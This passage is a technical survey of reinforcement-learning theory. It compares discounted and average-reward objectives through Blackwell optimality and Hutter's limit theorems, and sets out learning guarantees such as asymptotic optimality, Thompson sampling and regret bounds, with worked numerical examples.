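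At all 200 steps, the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 planned to take one more small reward and then spend six steps pursuing the large one. Lamont and colleagues call this eternal procrastination. The reported effect of κ is puzzling, however, because a larger κ reduces the weight of distant rewards and should make the agent less patient. Even at κ = 3, the formula gives the large reward a weight of 1/16 and so a value of 62.5, compared with about 6.5 for taking small rewards over the same six steps. An exact planner would therefore pursue the large reward at every κ they tested.

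An exact planner can still procrastinate in the same environment if it discounts more steeply. With weights 1/(1+delay)³, pursuing the large reward immediately is worth about 4.6. Taking one small reward first is worth 4 + 1,000/343, or about 6.9, and taking two first is worth about 6.5. Rewards after the first large one do not change this order. At every step, the agent therefore plans to take one more small reward and then leave, so it never leaves.

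Lamont and colleagues attribute the power-law agent's gradual switch to its growing horizon. But even at the first step, the large reward is worth about 164 under their weights, compared with less than 10 for six steps of small rewards, so an exact planner would pursue it from the beginning. The delay may come from the planner's search, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions when choosing which futures to sample. Power-law weights shrink all values as the agent ages, while the bonus stays the same size, so an older agent samples the long route more often and is more likely to find the large reward. Lamont and colleagues reduced the bonus for this agent to keep it from overwhelming the values.

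They found inconsistent actions only in the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8. Their test compared each action only with the plan from one step earlier, to avoid false alarms from unreliable plans deep in the search. It can therefore miss gradual changes. In the choice between rewards of 0.6 and 1.0, the hyperbolic agent changes its plan when the smaller reward is still two steps away. By the time it takes that reward, its action matches the previous step's plan, so the test misses the change.

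Because AIμ knows its environment, the simulations test planning without learning. An agent that had to learn would not know about the reward of 1,000 and would have to give up small rewards for six consecutive steps to discover it. Experiments with AIμ therefore cannot show whether a longer horizon would make such exploration worthwhile.

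## Limit theorems connecting discounted and average reward

As a discounting agent's horizon grows, its goal becomes more like average reward. Theorists compare the two goals either by raising γ towards 1 with the agent's history fixed, or by keeping the discount weights fixed and letting time go to infinity. The first method works well in finite MDPs, and the second leads to a theorem about any stream of rewards.

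### Raising γ in a finite MDP

Suppose a policy earns the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and let Aₘ be the average of the first m. Each reward is the difference between two running totals, rₘ = mAₘ − (m−1)Aₘ₋₁. Substituting this into the normalised return and collecting terms gives

(1−γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = (1−γ)²(A₁ + 2γA₂ + 3γ²A₃ + …)

The coefficients of the averages on the right add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, each coefficient shrinks to 0, so the weight moves to later and later averages. If the averages converge, the normalised return therefore converges to the same limit. When rewards are random, the calculation applies to their expectations. In a finite MDP, the averages converge for any policy that depends only on the current state, so (1−γ)V tends to that policy's average reward.

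An expansion that David Blackwell published in 1962 separates what survives this limit from what disappears:

V = (average reward)/(1−γ) + bias + error

The bias is the total amount by which the policy's rewards exceed or fall short of their average, and it depends on the starting state but not on γ. The error tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives an example with two loops of two steps each. The first gives rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, …, the second gives 0, 2, 0, 2, …, and both average 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the first loop has value 100 + 0.5 + 0.0025 and the second has value 100 − 0.5 − 0.0025. After normalisation, both values tend to 1 as γ approaches 1.

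Blackwell wanted a criterion sensitive to such differences. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ above some threshold below 1. He proved that every finite MDP has such a policy. For each γ, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, and a finite MDP has only finitely many policies of this kind. The value of each one solves a finite set of linear equations whose coefficients contain γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Above the largest of these values below 1, the ranking of the policies doesn't change, so a policy that is optimal there is Blackwell-optimal.

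By the same argument, the whole range of γ divides into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy, as Richard Smallwood observed in 1966. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) notes that a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward. The converse is false, because the loop that gives reward 0 first has the highest average reward but is never the better choice.

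Arthur Veinott defined a series of criteria between these two in 1969. He called a policy n-discount optimal if its advantage over any other policy, divided by (1−γ)ⁿ, has a limit of at least 0 as γ approaches 1. For n = −1, this multiplies the advantage by 1−γ and compares only average rewards, so both of Schneckenreither's loops meet the criterion. For n = 0, it compares the unnormalised values directly. The loop that gives its reward first leads by 2/(1+γ), which tends to 1, so the other loop fails the criterion. Each higher n breaks ties left by the previous one, and Dewanto and Gallagher report that once n equals the number of states, the criterion coincides with Blackwell optimality.

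### How patient is patient enough?

Blackwell's theorem establishes that a threshold exists but does not give its value. In another of Schneckenreither's examples, adapted from work by Sridhar Mahadevan, the agent repeatedly chooses between two errands. The printer loop takes five steps and gives a reward of 5 on the last. The mail loop takes ten steps and gives a reward of 20 on the last. (One passage of the paper lists the mail reward as 10, but only 20 matches its stated average of 2 per step.) These rewards exceed 1, but dividing them all by 20 would not change any comparison.

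The first payment from the printer loop has weight γ⁴, and the agent is then back where it started, so V = 5γ⁴ + γ⁵V. Solving this, and the corresponding equation for the mail loop, gives

printer: 5γ⁴/(1−γ⁵)

mail: 20γ⁹/(1−γ¹⁰)

Since 1−γ¹⁰ = (1−γ⁵)(1+γ⁵), the mail loop is better when 4γ⁵ > 1 + γ⁵, which means γ⁵ > 1/3, or γ > 3^(−1/5) ≈ 0.803. At this threshold, both loops are worth about 3.11. Below the threshold, the discounting agent runs the printer loop forever and earns half the average reward it could.

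| γ | Printer loop, normalised value | Mail loop, normalised value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.609 | 0.601 |
| 0.9 | 0.801 | 1.190 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 1.911 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.991 |

The expansion helps to explain the crossing. For γ near 1, the printer loop is worth about 1/(1−γ) − 2 and the mail loop about 2/(1−γ) − 9. The mail loop has the lower bias because its reward comes later, and its higher average reward outweighs this only if γ is close enough to 1.

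Changing the loop lengths or rewards can move the threshold almost anywhere. If the loops take 500 and 1,000 steps and the rewards stay the same, the condition becomes γ⁵⁰⁰ > 1/3, and the threshold rises to about 0.998. If the loops keep their original lengths but the mail reward is only 10.01, the mail loop still has a slightly higher average, at 1.001 per step, but the agent needs a γ above 0.9996 to prefer it. Therefore, no fixed γ below 1 is safe for all finite MDPs, even if the number of states is known.

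A designer who also knows how finely the rewards and transition probabilities are specified can calculate a safe value of γ, but it may be too close to 1 to be useful in practice. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games, with MDPs as the one-player case. It reports that with random transitions and n states, 1/(1−γ) at the threshold can be of the order of 2^(n/3), which for 60 states is about a million, up to a constant factor. The running time of the usual algorithms for discounted problems grows with 1/(1−γ).

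### Arbitrary streams of rewards

Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, from 2006, needs no states at all. It takes any stream of rewards between 0 and 1, from whatever environment and policy, and any weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … attached to fixed time steps. The weights must be positive, never increase and have a finite sum. With Γₖ for the weight remaining from step k onwards, the theorem compares

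Aₘ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m

Vₖ = (wₖrₖ + wₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …)/Γₖ

Aₘ is the average reward over the first m steps, and Vₖ is the discounted value from step k onward. Hutter proves that if Aₘ has a limit as m grows and Vₖ has a limit as k grows, the two limits are equal. The discount sequence stays fixed as k grows, so this limit differs from the one in which γ approaches 1.

Either limit can exist without the other. In one reward sequence, blocks of ones and zeros alternate, and each block is one step longer than the last: 1, 00, 111, 0000, and so on. The average reward is 100/190 ≈ 0.526 after 19 blocks and 100/210 ≈ 0.476 after 20. It converges to 1/2 because each new block makes up a smaller fraction of the sequence so far.

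An agent with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to distant rewards. At the start of the 51st block, which consists of ones, that block has 99.5% of the remaining weight, so the normalised value is above 0.99. At the start of the 50th block, which consists of zeros, the value is below 0.01. Later blocks push these values still closer to 1 and 0, so the values do not converge. With γ = 0.999, the same swings occur once the blocks are thousands of steps long. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), by contrast, the 51st block has less than 4% of the remaining weight and later blocks have even less, so the values average over more and more blocks and converge to 1/2.

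The connection between discounted and average reward depends on whether the horizon grows at least as fast as the agent's age. Hutter measures the horizon by Γₖ/wₖ, the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every step used as much as the present one.

| Weights | Γₖ/wₖ | Does a limit of Aₘ guarantee one for Vₖ? | Does a limit of Vₖ guarantee one for Aₘ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 1/(1−γ), constant | No | Yes |
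| 1/(k(k+1)) | k + 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/(k ln²k) | About k ln k | Yes | No |

If this horizon grows at least in proportion to k, convergence of the average implies convergence of the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to k, convergence of the discounted value implies convergence of the average. Hutter also shows that neither condition can be relaxed. For any non-increasing weights that violate one of them, he constructs a stream for which the corresponding implication fails. In the bottom row, the second implication fails for the stream with blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3, as the section on undiscounted goals showed, but its discounted value under the weights 1/(k ln²k) converges to 1/2.

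The proof for a fast-growing horizon rewrites the discounted value as a mixture of averages. Let dⱼ = wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁, which is never negative because the weights never increase. Each weight wᵢ is the sum of dⱼ over all j from i onwards, so

Vₖ = (1/Γₖ) × Σ over j ≥ k of dⱼ × [jAⱼ − (k−1)Aₖ₋₁]

where the bracket is the sum of the rewards from step k to step j. Suppose that from step k−1 onwards every average lies within ε of a number α. The coefficients of the averages Aⱼ add up to 1 + (k−1)wₖ/Γₖ, and the coefficient of Aₖ₋₁ takes the excess (k−1)wₖ/Γₖ away again. The value Vₖ therefore lies within

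ε × (1 + 2(k−1)wₖ/Γₖ)

of α. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the ratio wₖ/Γₖ is 1/(k+1), so the error stays below 3ε and vanishes with ε. With geometric weights the ratio is the constant 1−γ, so the bound grows with k and guarantees nothing.

For a slow-growing horizon, Hutter does the reverse and writes the average reward between steps k and m as a mixture of the discounted values from those steps. Some weight always falls on rewards after step m, and the proof subtracts it. This excess is Γₘ₊₁/(wₘ(m−k+1)), which stays bounded for m ≥ 2k if the horizon grows no faster than linearly. If the discounted values converge to α, so does the average over the second half of any long stretch, and joining such halves gives the average over the whole stretch. The general theorem must also cover horizons that alternate between growing too fast and too slowly. For these, the first argument still works at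 infinitely many steps, which is enough to show that the two limits agree, since both exist by assumption.

Without the requirement that weights never increase, the discounted value need not converge to the average reward. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and a designer gives positive weight only to the steps with reward 0, the discounted value is always 0, although the average is 1/2.

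Hutter's theorem applies to the discounted value and average reward of a given reward stream, and does not imply that maximising one maximises the other. An agent with γ = 0.8 on the printer loop has a normalised discounted value of 0.61 at the start of each round and 1.49 just before each payment. Because this value keeps oscillating, it has no limit and the theorem does not apply. The agent's average reward is 1, half the best available.

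### Averaging discounted values over states

That variation within a loop is central to a well-known attack on discounting. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) considers tasks that never end and have too many states for the agent to store a separate choice for each. The agent must use a compact representation, such as a neural network, which can express only some policies. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy exists when policies are unrestricted, but there may be none among those a network can express. For example, one policy might have normalised values of 0.9 in the kitchen and 0.2 in the hall, while another has 0.5 and 0.4. Neither is better in both states, so neither is optimal.

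A single number requires a weighting of the states. Naik and colleagues reject the starting state as the basis for it, because a long-lived agent may never return there, and propose weighting each state by the share of time the agent spends in it. Let d(s) be that share under a given policy, r(s) the expected next reward in state s, and X the average of V(s) with the weights d(s). The Bellman equation says that V(s) equals r(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Averaging r(s) over the states gives the average reward. The next state has the same distribution d as the present one, so averaging its value gives X again. Therefore

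X = average reward + γX

X = (average reward)/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for all policies, so γ no longer affects their ranking. In the errand example with γ = 0.8, the printer loop's normalised values average 1 over its five states and the mail loop's average 2 over its ten, even though the printer loop has a slightly higher value in the state where the agent chooses between them. The mail loop's normalised value rises to 4.48 just before its reward, but the agent chooses in the state where that value is lowest.

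Ordinary algorithms do not maximise X. Q-learning, for example, picks the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, which is how an agent ends up on the printer loop. Naik and colleagues conclude that with such algorithms γ changes the problem itself, not just how well the agent solves it. Raising γ above the Blackwell threshold would fix this in principle, but they object that the threshold depends on the unknown environment and that most algorithms become less stable as γ nears 1. In Schneckenreither's trial on the errand task, raising γ also slowed learning. Q-learning converged on the wrong loop after 0.5 million steps with γ = 0.8, and on the right loop after 10.3 million with γ = 0.99. His method, which estimates the average reward separately and subtracts it from each reward, found the right loop in 1 million steps.

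The derivation of X relies on a stationary distribution, a distribution d such that if the agent's current state has distribution d, so does its next state. Naik and colleagues consider only finite MDPs and policies that depend on the current state alone, and they assume "mild conditions" under which the long-run distribution is the same from every starting state. A trap violates these conditions. Suppose the first action leads permanently either to a room that pays 1 or to a room that pays 0. The starting state has weight 0 in the long run, so the only state in which the agent has a choice does not contribute to X. Because the agent never leaves a room, any mixture of the two rooms is a stationary distribution, whichever action the policy prescribes. The designer therefore still has to specify the starting state to tell the good policy from the bad one.

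In general reinforcement learning, histories take the place of states, and no stationary distribution over them exists. A history of length 1 cannot follow another history, so its stationary probability would have to be 0. A history of length 2 can only follow one of length 1, so its probability would also be 0, and so on for every length. The probabilities would then add up to 0 instead of 1.

Averaging over time instead of over states avoids this problem. Adding up Majeed's recursion Gₙ = Rₙ₊₁ + γGₙ₊₁ for the first T steps gives

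(1−γ)(G₁ + … + G_T) = (R₂ + … + R_{T+1}) + γ(G_{T+1} − G₁)

No return exceeds 1/(1−γ), so after division by T the last term is at most γ/((1−γ)T) in absolute value. With γ = 0.99 and a million steps, the average normalised return and the average reward differ by less than 0.0001. The bound holds for any reward stream in any environment. In the block sequence, for instance, the normalised values swing between 0 and 1 while their running average converges to 1/2.

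The equivalence still holds without states, but it is less useful as an argument for average reward. In a recurrent MDP, the time average of the returns is equivalent to a limit average that always exists and does not depend on where the agent starts. In a general environment, the limit average may not exist, and it is unaffected by any finite delay, as with the lazy agents described earlier.

The criticism that the optimum is undefined also applies less to Majeed's framework, which does not restrict policies, so one policy can be optimal at every history. The criticism becomes relevant when he replaces histories with abstract states, because the agent must then act the same way at all histories with the same label. His guarantees bound the loss at each history relative to the unrestricted optimum, so they do not require ranking the restricted policies. But if an abstraction is too coarse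 for those bounds to be informative, a designer choosing among the restricted policies faces the problem that Naik and colleagues describe.

### Beyond finite Markov models

Blackwell's proof relies on there being finitely many policies to compare and finitely many crossings between any two. The wait-or-take environment has infinitely many waiting times, and the best waiting time keeps growing as γ rises, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal there. Two policies can also cross infinitely many times when there are finitely many states. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) proves this for robust MDPs, in which the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and evaluates each policy by its worst case. The worst case changes with γ, so values need no longer be ratios of polynomials. In the paper's example, the best policy keeps changing as γ approaches 1, and no policy is Blackwell-optimal,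 even one that uses the whole history.

A small tolerance removes many of these failures. A policy is Blackwell ε-optimal if its normalised value is within ε of the best for every γ close enough to 1. In version B of the wait-or-take environment, where the reward repeats forever, taking at step 100 has a normalised value of 0.99γ⁹⁹. This is within 0.02 of the best possible for every γ from 0.9999 upwards, although for each such γ, taking at some later step is slightly better.

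Game theorists study a stronger version of this property, the uniform value. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) defines a game as having a uniform value if, for every ε, a single strategy is ε-optimal for all sufficiently long finite horizons and all sufficiently patient discounters. A designer who has such a strategy need not choose between averaging and discounting, or know the exact horizon. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value. According to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025), the strategies they found are also near-optimal for the lim inf of the average reward.

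Some environments that require memory also have a uniform value. In a partially observable MDP, such as the vending machine with the blank display, finitely many states follow the Markov rule, but the agent sees only signals from them. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) studies the uniform value in this setting and cites earlier work by Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille on Blackwell optimality under partial observation.

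*Percolation Markov Decision Processes* (2026) obtains a uniform value for certain decision problems in which the environment itself is drawn at random. For one class of these problems, the construction resembles the block sequence: the agent follows an optimal plan for one step, then for two steps, then for three, and so on. After n blocks it has acted for n(n+1)/2 steps, and its average reward is a weighted average of the best values for horizons 1 to n, with the most weight on long horizons. If those values converge, so does the agent's average. Stopping in the middle of a block changes the average little, since a block of about n steps is a vanishing fraction of n(n+1)/2. The agent must still be able to do well from wherever the previous block left it, and the paper proves this by showing that values converge uniformly over the positions the agent can reach.

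No such result can hold for all history-based environments. For example, suppose the reward does not depend on the agent's actions and is 1 up to step 100, 0 up to step 10,000, 1 up to step 1,000,000, and so on, with each switch at a step number a hundred times the last. The normalised value at the start is about 0.1 for γ = 0.999, about 0.9 for γ = 0.99999, and about 0.1 again for γ = 0.9999999. It has no limit as γ approaches 1, and neither does the average reward as the number of steps grows. Every policy is Blackwell-optimal in this environment because all policies receive the same rewards, so the existence of a Blackwell-optimal policy does not guarantee that discounted and average values converge.

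Recent work on robust MDPs also finds that memory can be essential even when the agent fully observes the state. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (Vieille, 2025) studies an agent whose opponent must use the same rule at every visit to a state. Blackwell ε-optimal strategies exist in finite stochastic games, but against such an opponent there may be none that depends only on the current state and the time.

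*Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) explains how memory can help under average reward. An agent that remembers its history can learn which rule its opponent follows and adapt to it. If the agent can always get back to the states that matter, the reward it loses while learning does not affect its long-run average. In one of the paper's examples, such an agent achieves a higher guaranteed average than any policy that looks only at the current state. Under a discounted objective, the lost reward would matter because early rewards carry the most weight.

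## Learning theorems: which kinds of optimality an agent can reach

Even when the discounted return is fixed, whether a learning agent can succeed depends on how close to the best value its policy must come, and when.

### Three targets

The gap at a history h is V*(h) − V(h), the value that the agent's policy loses there compared with the best policy. Majeed defines three sets of policies by how small the gap must be:

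1. At every history, the gap is at most ε.
2. In the limit, the gap is at most ε with probability 1. For every δ > 0, it eventually stays below ε + δ.
3. On average, the gap is at most ε in the limit with probability 1. The condition is the same as the second, but it applies to the mean of the first n gaps.

The first condition covers all possible histories, including those the policy would never produce, while the other two cover only the histories the agent actually goes through.

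Each set contains the one before it. A gap that never exceeds ε cannot exceed it in the limit, so the first condition implies the second. To show that the second implies the third, let δ > 0 and let N be a step after which the gap stays below ε + δ. No gap exceeds 1/(1−γ), so the first N steps add at most N/((1−γ)n) to the average over n steps, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. In the limit, the average is therefore at most ε + δ for every δ > 0, and so at most ε.

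The sets also differ. Suppose an environment gives reward 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one at every step. A policy that errs only on the first ten steps meets the second condition with ε = 0, but not the first. A policy that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on meets only the third. With γ = 0.9, each error lowers the value at its own step by 1, at the step before by 0.9, and so on, for a total of less than 10. The 100 errors in the first 10,000 steps therefore raise the average gap by less than 0.1, and over longer runs the average tends to 0.

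Majeed gives another form of the second condition, in which the gap exceeds ε at only finitely many steps. He calls the two forms equivalent, but this form is slightly stronger. For example, a gap of ε + 1/n at step n tends to ε but exceeds ε at every step. The difference rarely matters, because such a gap exceeds 1.01ε only finitely often.

Counting errors leads to a more demanding target, known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Leike defines an agent's sample complexity as a number C such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap exceeds ε on at most C steps. A PAC policy needs a C that grows only polynomially in quantities such as 1/ε and 1/(1−γ). Majeed describes PAC policies as a subclass of those that are ε-optimal in the limit, although strictly a PAC policy may miss that target with probability δ. For finite MDPs, the best bound that Leike reports is, up to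 logarithmic factors,

K/(ε²(1−γ)³) × log(1/δ)

where K is the number of transitions that have a positive probability. Halving ε quadruples the bound, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000. The bound limits how many errors the agent makes but not when it makes them, so the last one may come after a billion steps.

### Traps

An agent can meet the second and third conditions by making all reward unreachable. In the environment from the previous section, the first action leads permanently to a room that pays 1 or to a room that pays 0. A policy that chooses the second room loses all the reward it could have earned. But once the agent is in that room, no policy can earn anything, so the gap is 0 from then on and the policy is optimal in the limit, even with ε = 0.

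Majeed warns that this weakness affects every target stated in terms of "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. The probability is over the histories that the learning agent produces. An agent that knew the environment would have produced different histories, and the learner may do very badly by comparison.

The first target rules this behaviour out, but no learner can meet it in general. Suppose a second environment has the two rooms swapped. Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it goes left with probability p, it loses a fraction 1 − p of the best possible value in one environment and a fraction p in the other, so it loses at least half in one of them. The first target still suits Majeed's bounds on abstractions, which compare a policy with the optimum of a given environment and so do not count the value lost in finding out which environment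 the agent faces.

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter call a place like the second room a "hell" state. They regard the problem as unavoidable for agents that learn in environments without ergodicity, and they point out that it also affects PAC algorithms for arbitrary finite MDPs. Assuming ergodicity removes the problem but also excludes every environment in which a mistake can be permanent.

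### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter set ε to 0. They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if its gap tends to 0 in every environment of a given class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average gap does. Their class contains all deterministic environments that a computer program can simulate. Lattimore and Hutter use normalised values, as do the other theorems below, so every gap lies between 0 and 1.

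They prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, for any computable discount sequence whose remaining weight is always positive. To illustrate the proof with γ = 0.9, suppose that at each step the agent can go up for a reward of 1/2 or down for nothing. The next three rewards carry 27% of the weight, so going down three times in a row lowers the value by more than 0.13. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must therefore stop going down three times in a row after some step T.

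We can now alter the environment so that, after step T, the third consecutive move down and every later move down give a reward of 1. The policy never encounters the change because it never makes the third move. It still earns at most 1/2 per step, while going down forever would be worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the gap never falls below 0.31. The argument also covers uncomputable policies, because the altered environment has to contain only the number T, not the policy.

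Weak optimality is easier because it permits infinitely many errors, provided they become rare enough. Still, no computable deterministic policy can achieve it, whatever the discount sequence. For any such policy, there is an environment that runs the policy's program and gives reward 0 when the agent takes the action the program outputs, and 1 otherwise. The gap is 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter do not consider this a serious practical obstacle. The environment has to be about as complex as the agent and work against it, which seems unusual unless the agent is facing another learner.

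For policies that need not be computable, the answer depends on the discount sequence. With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy. It works from a list of all the environments in the class and acts as follows:

1. It takes the first environment on the list that agrees with the whole history as its current model.
2. At step n, it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n. The burst lasts about log n steps, and the agent chooses its actions by tossing a coin.
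3. At all other times, it follows the best policy for its current model.

The model can only move down the list, and it can never move past the true environment, which is always consistent with the history. It therefore changes finitely often and settles on some environment ν. Suppose the best policy for ν kept losing value on average in the true environment. Then infinitely many bursts would start at steps where the loss is noticeable. At such a step, acting optimally for the true environment over one effective horizon would produce a percept that contradicts ν. If the horizon is h steps, coin tosses produce those actions with probability about 2^(−h) in each sufficiently long burst, so they would eventually refute ν. But the model stays at ν once it has settled there, so the loss must vanish on average.

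With natural logarithms, the exploration bursts take up only about a hundred of the agent's first million steps. They must keep getting longer, however, because the agent does not know how many steps of apparently bad behaviour it might need to reach something better.

Geometric discounting makes this possible because it keeps the horizon h constant, so exploration bursts of log n steps eventually become longer than h. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy of the kind they consider is weakly optimal. In their proof, the agent starts in an environment where going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 1/4. If a policy went down at every step from t to 2t, for infinitely many t, its average value would repeatedly fall at least 1/64 below 1/2. A weakly optimal policy must therefore eventually stop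 exploring for that long. The environment can then be altered so that going down from some later step t to step 2t unlocks a reward of 1 for every further move down. Always going down is then worth at least 5/8, while the policy never unlocks the reward and gets at most 1/2, so it remains at least 1/8 below the optimal value.

Hutter's growing horizons thus make learning harder, because an agent that cares about the next t steps at age t has to test plans that take t steps, and each test takes time proportional to its age. Lattimore and Hutter expected their positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than log t, and left the full classification open. They also considered replacing discounting with Legg and Hutter's rule that an environment's total reward may not exceed 1. Under that rule, the impossibility results still hold but the positive result does not.

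### Exploring at random

The argument against strong optimality need not apply to a policy that acts at random. In the up-and-down environment, suppose the agent goes down at step n with probability n^(−1/3), independently at each step. The probability of three moves down in a row is then about 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so such runs keep occurring, and the agent will discover any reward that three moves down unlock. Yet the expected loss from future exploration, computed at step n, tends to 0 as n grows.

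*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* extends this possibility to stochastic environments. Its agent, Inq, starts with a positive prior probability for every environment in a countable class that includes the true one, such as the class of all computable environments. Its probability of exploring depends on how much information it expects to gain by doing so over various numbers of steps. The available information is finite, so this probability tends to 0. Before exploration fades, the agent learns the effects of every course of action that matters within its horizon, and its gap tends to 0 with probability 1. The proof assumes a bounded horizon.

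*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves a weaker guarantee for a simpler agent. Thompson sampling was introduced in 1933 for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The general version keeps a posterior probability for each environment in a countable class. It repeatedly draws an environment at random according to these probabilities and follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon. The fraction of the discount weight that lies beyond this horizon shrinks to 0 over time.

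The theorem requires only that the class contain the true environment and that the discount weights have a finite sum. Under these conditions, the expected gap tends to 0, which is called asymptotic optimality in mean. The proof starts from the standard fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate. Environments that the evidence rules out lose their posterior weight, and the true environment never loses all of its weight.

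Suppose a false environment ρ keeps a weight of 0.1. The agent then draws ρ twice in a row with probability 0.01. Two draws are necessary because the agent may look ahead beyond the current period. If ρ and the true environment μ differed by 0.5 in the probability of some outcome under ρ's best policy, they would differ by at least 0.005 in the probability of that outcome under the agent's own behaviour. The agent would notice such a difference, so it cannot last.

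The same reasoning applies to μ's best policy, which the agent also follows from time to time, so that policy is worth nearly as much in ρ as in μ. ρ's best policy is worth at least as much in ρ as μ's best policy is, and it is worth nearly the same in μ as in ρ. Following ρ's best policy in μ therefore loses little, even though ρ is false.

Convergence in mean allows large errors to recur forever, as long as their probability tends to 0. The table compares four patterns of gaps. Any random draws are independent, and all gaps not mentioned are 0.

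| Steps with a gap of 1 | Gap tends to 0 | Average gap tends to 0 | Expected gap tends to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first ten | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, … | No | Yes | No |
| Each step n with probability 1/n | No | Yes | Yes |
| The whole block from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1, with probability 1/k | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows how Thompson sampling can be optimal in mean even with the weights 1/(k(k+1)), for which Lattimore and Hutter proved weak optimality impossible. The agent still explores for very long periods. Each period lowers the average over its life so far, but the probability that it is exploring at any particular step tends to 0. Optimality in mean neither implies the average condition nor follows from it, so it lies outside Majeed's chain of three sets.

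None of these results gives a rate of learning. Leike and colleagues call optimality in mean a weaker variant of PAC without a rate, and they think concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes of environments.

### From small gaps to small regret

Regret, unlike asymptotic optimality, counts losses at the beginning. An agent's regret over T steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for those steps, chosen with full knowledge of the environment, minus the agent's own expected total. Both totals are undiscounted, even if the agent's own objective is discounted. Researchers usually call a class of environments learnable if some agent's regret grows more slowly than T in all of them, because the loss per step then tends to 0.

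In a bandit problem with K machines, the worst-case regret after T steps is at least of the order of √(KT), so running four times as long doubles this bound. For ergodic MDPs with S states and A actions, Leike cites an algorithm whose regret is at most dS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the diameter, the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another for the worst pair of states.

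When environments can contain traps, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T. Every agent has a regret of at least about T/2 in one of the two environments with swapped rooms. Leike and colleagues therefore add a recoverability assumption, which they call unavoidable, and some minor conditions on the discount sequence. They prove that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret under these assumptions.

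With geometric discounting, an identity from the previous section shows why this works. Over a long run, the average of an agent's normalised returns is almost the same as its average reward. Take recoverability to mean that the expected best achievable value at step t is nearly the same whatever policy the agent has followed up to then, with a difference that tends to 0 as t grows. Compare a learner that is optimal in mean with any rival policy:

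1. The learner's average reward is close to the average of its own values.
2. Those values are, in expectation, close to the best achievable values at the histories the learner reaches.
3. By recoverability, the best achievable values are about as high there as at the histories the rival reaches.
4. The rival's own values cannot be higher than the best achievable ones, and they average out to its average reward.

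So the rival's average reward can exceed the learner's only by an amount that tends to 0. The third step fails in the trap example, because the best achievable value in the second room stays at 0 while the rival has a value of 1. The discount sequence matters in the first and last steps. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, the values up to step T depend heavily on rewards after step T, so they need not match the average reward up to step T.

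The same argument shows that in recoverable environments, a learner that approaches the optimal discounted return for a fixed γ also approaches the best average reward. The printer and mail errands, where an agent with γ = 0.8 earned half the best average, are not recoverable in this sense. On the errand loops, the best discounted value depends on how far the agent is from its next reward. A policy that follows the mail loop keeps visiting states whose best value is higher, so the third step of the argument fails, even though the agent can always return to its starting point. Recoverability therefore requires more than the ability to undo a mistake, unless the horizon grows enough to make the position within a loop irrelevant.

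### A model-free agent with a tolerance

Kim and Lee prove that for AIQI, the agent that predicts its own returns, the gap is eventually at most ε with probability 1 in every environment of the class it is built for. This is Majeed's second target, in normalised units. AIQI acts at random with a small fixed probability τ and otherwise chooses the action with the highest predicted return, so Lattimore and Hutter's theorem about deterministic policies does not apply.

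Kim and Lee's theorem gives explicit parameter settings for geometric discounting with factor γ. The exploration probability τ may be at most ε(1−γ)/10, and the agent must round returns to multiples of 1/M, with M at least 10/(ε(1−γ)). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent explores on at most one step in a thousand, distinguishes at least 1,000 levels of return, and must predict returns over 66 steps. It feeds past returns into each predictor only at intervals of at least 104 steps, because it cannot compute a return until the rewards have arrived.

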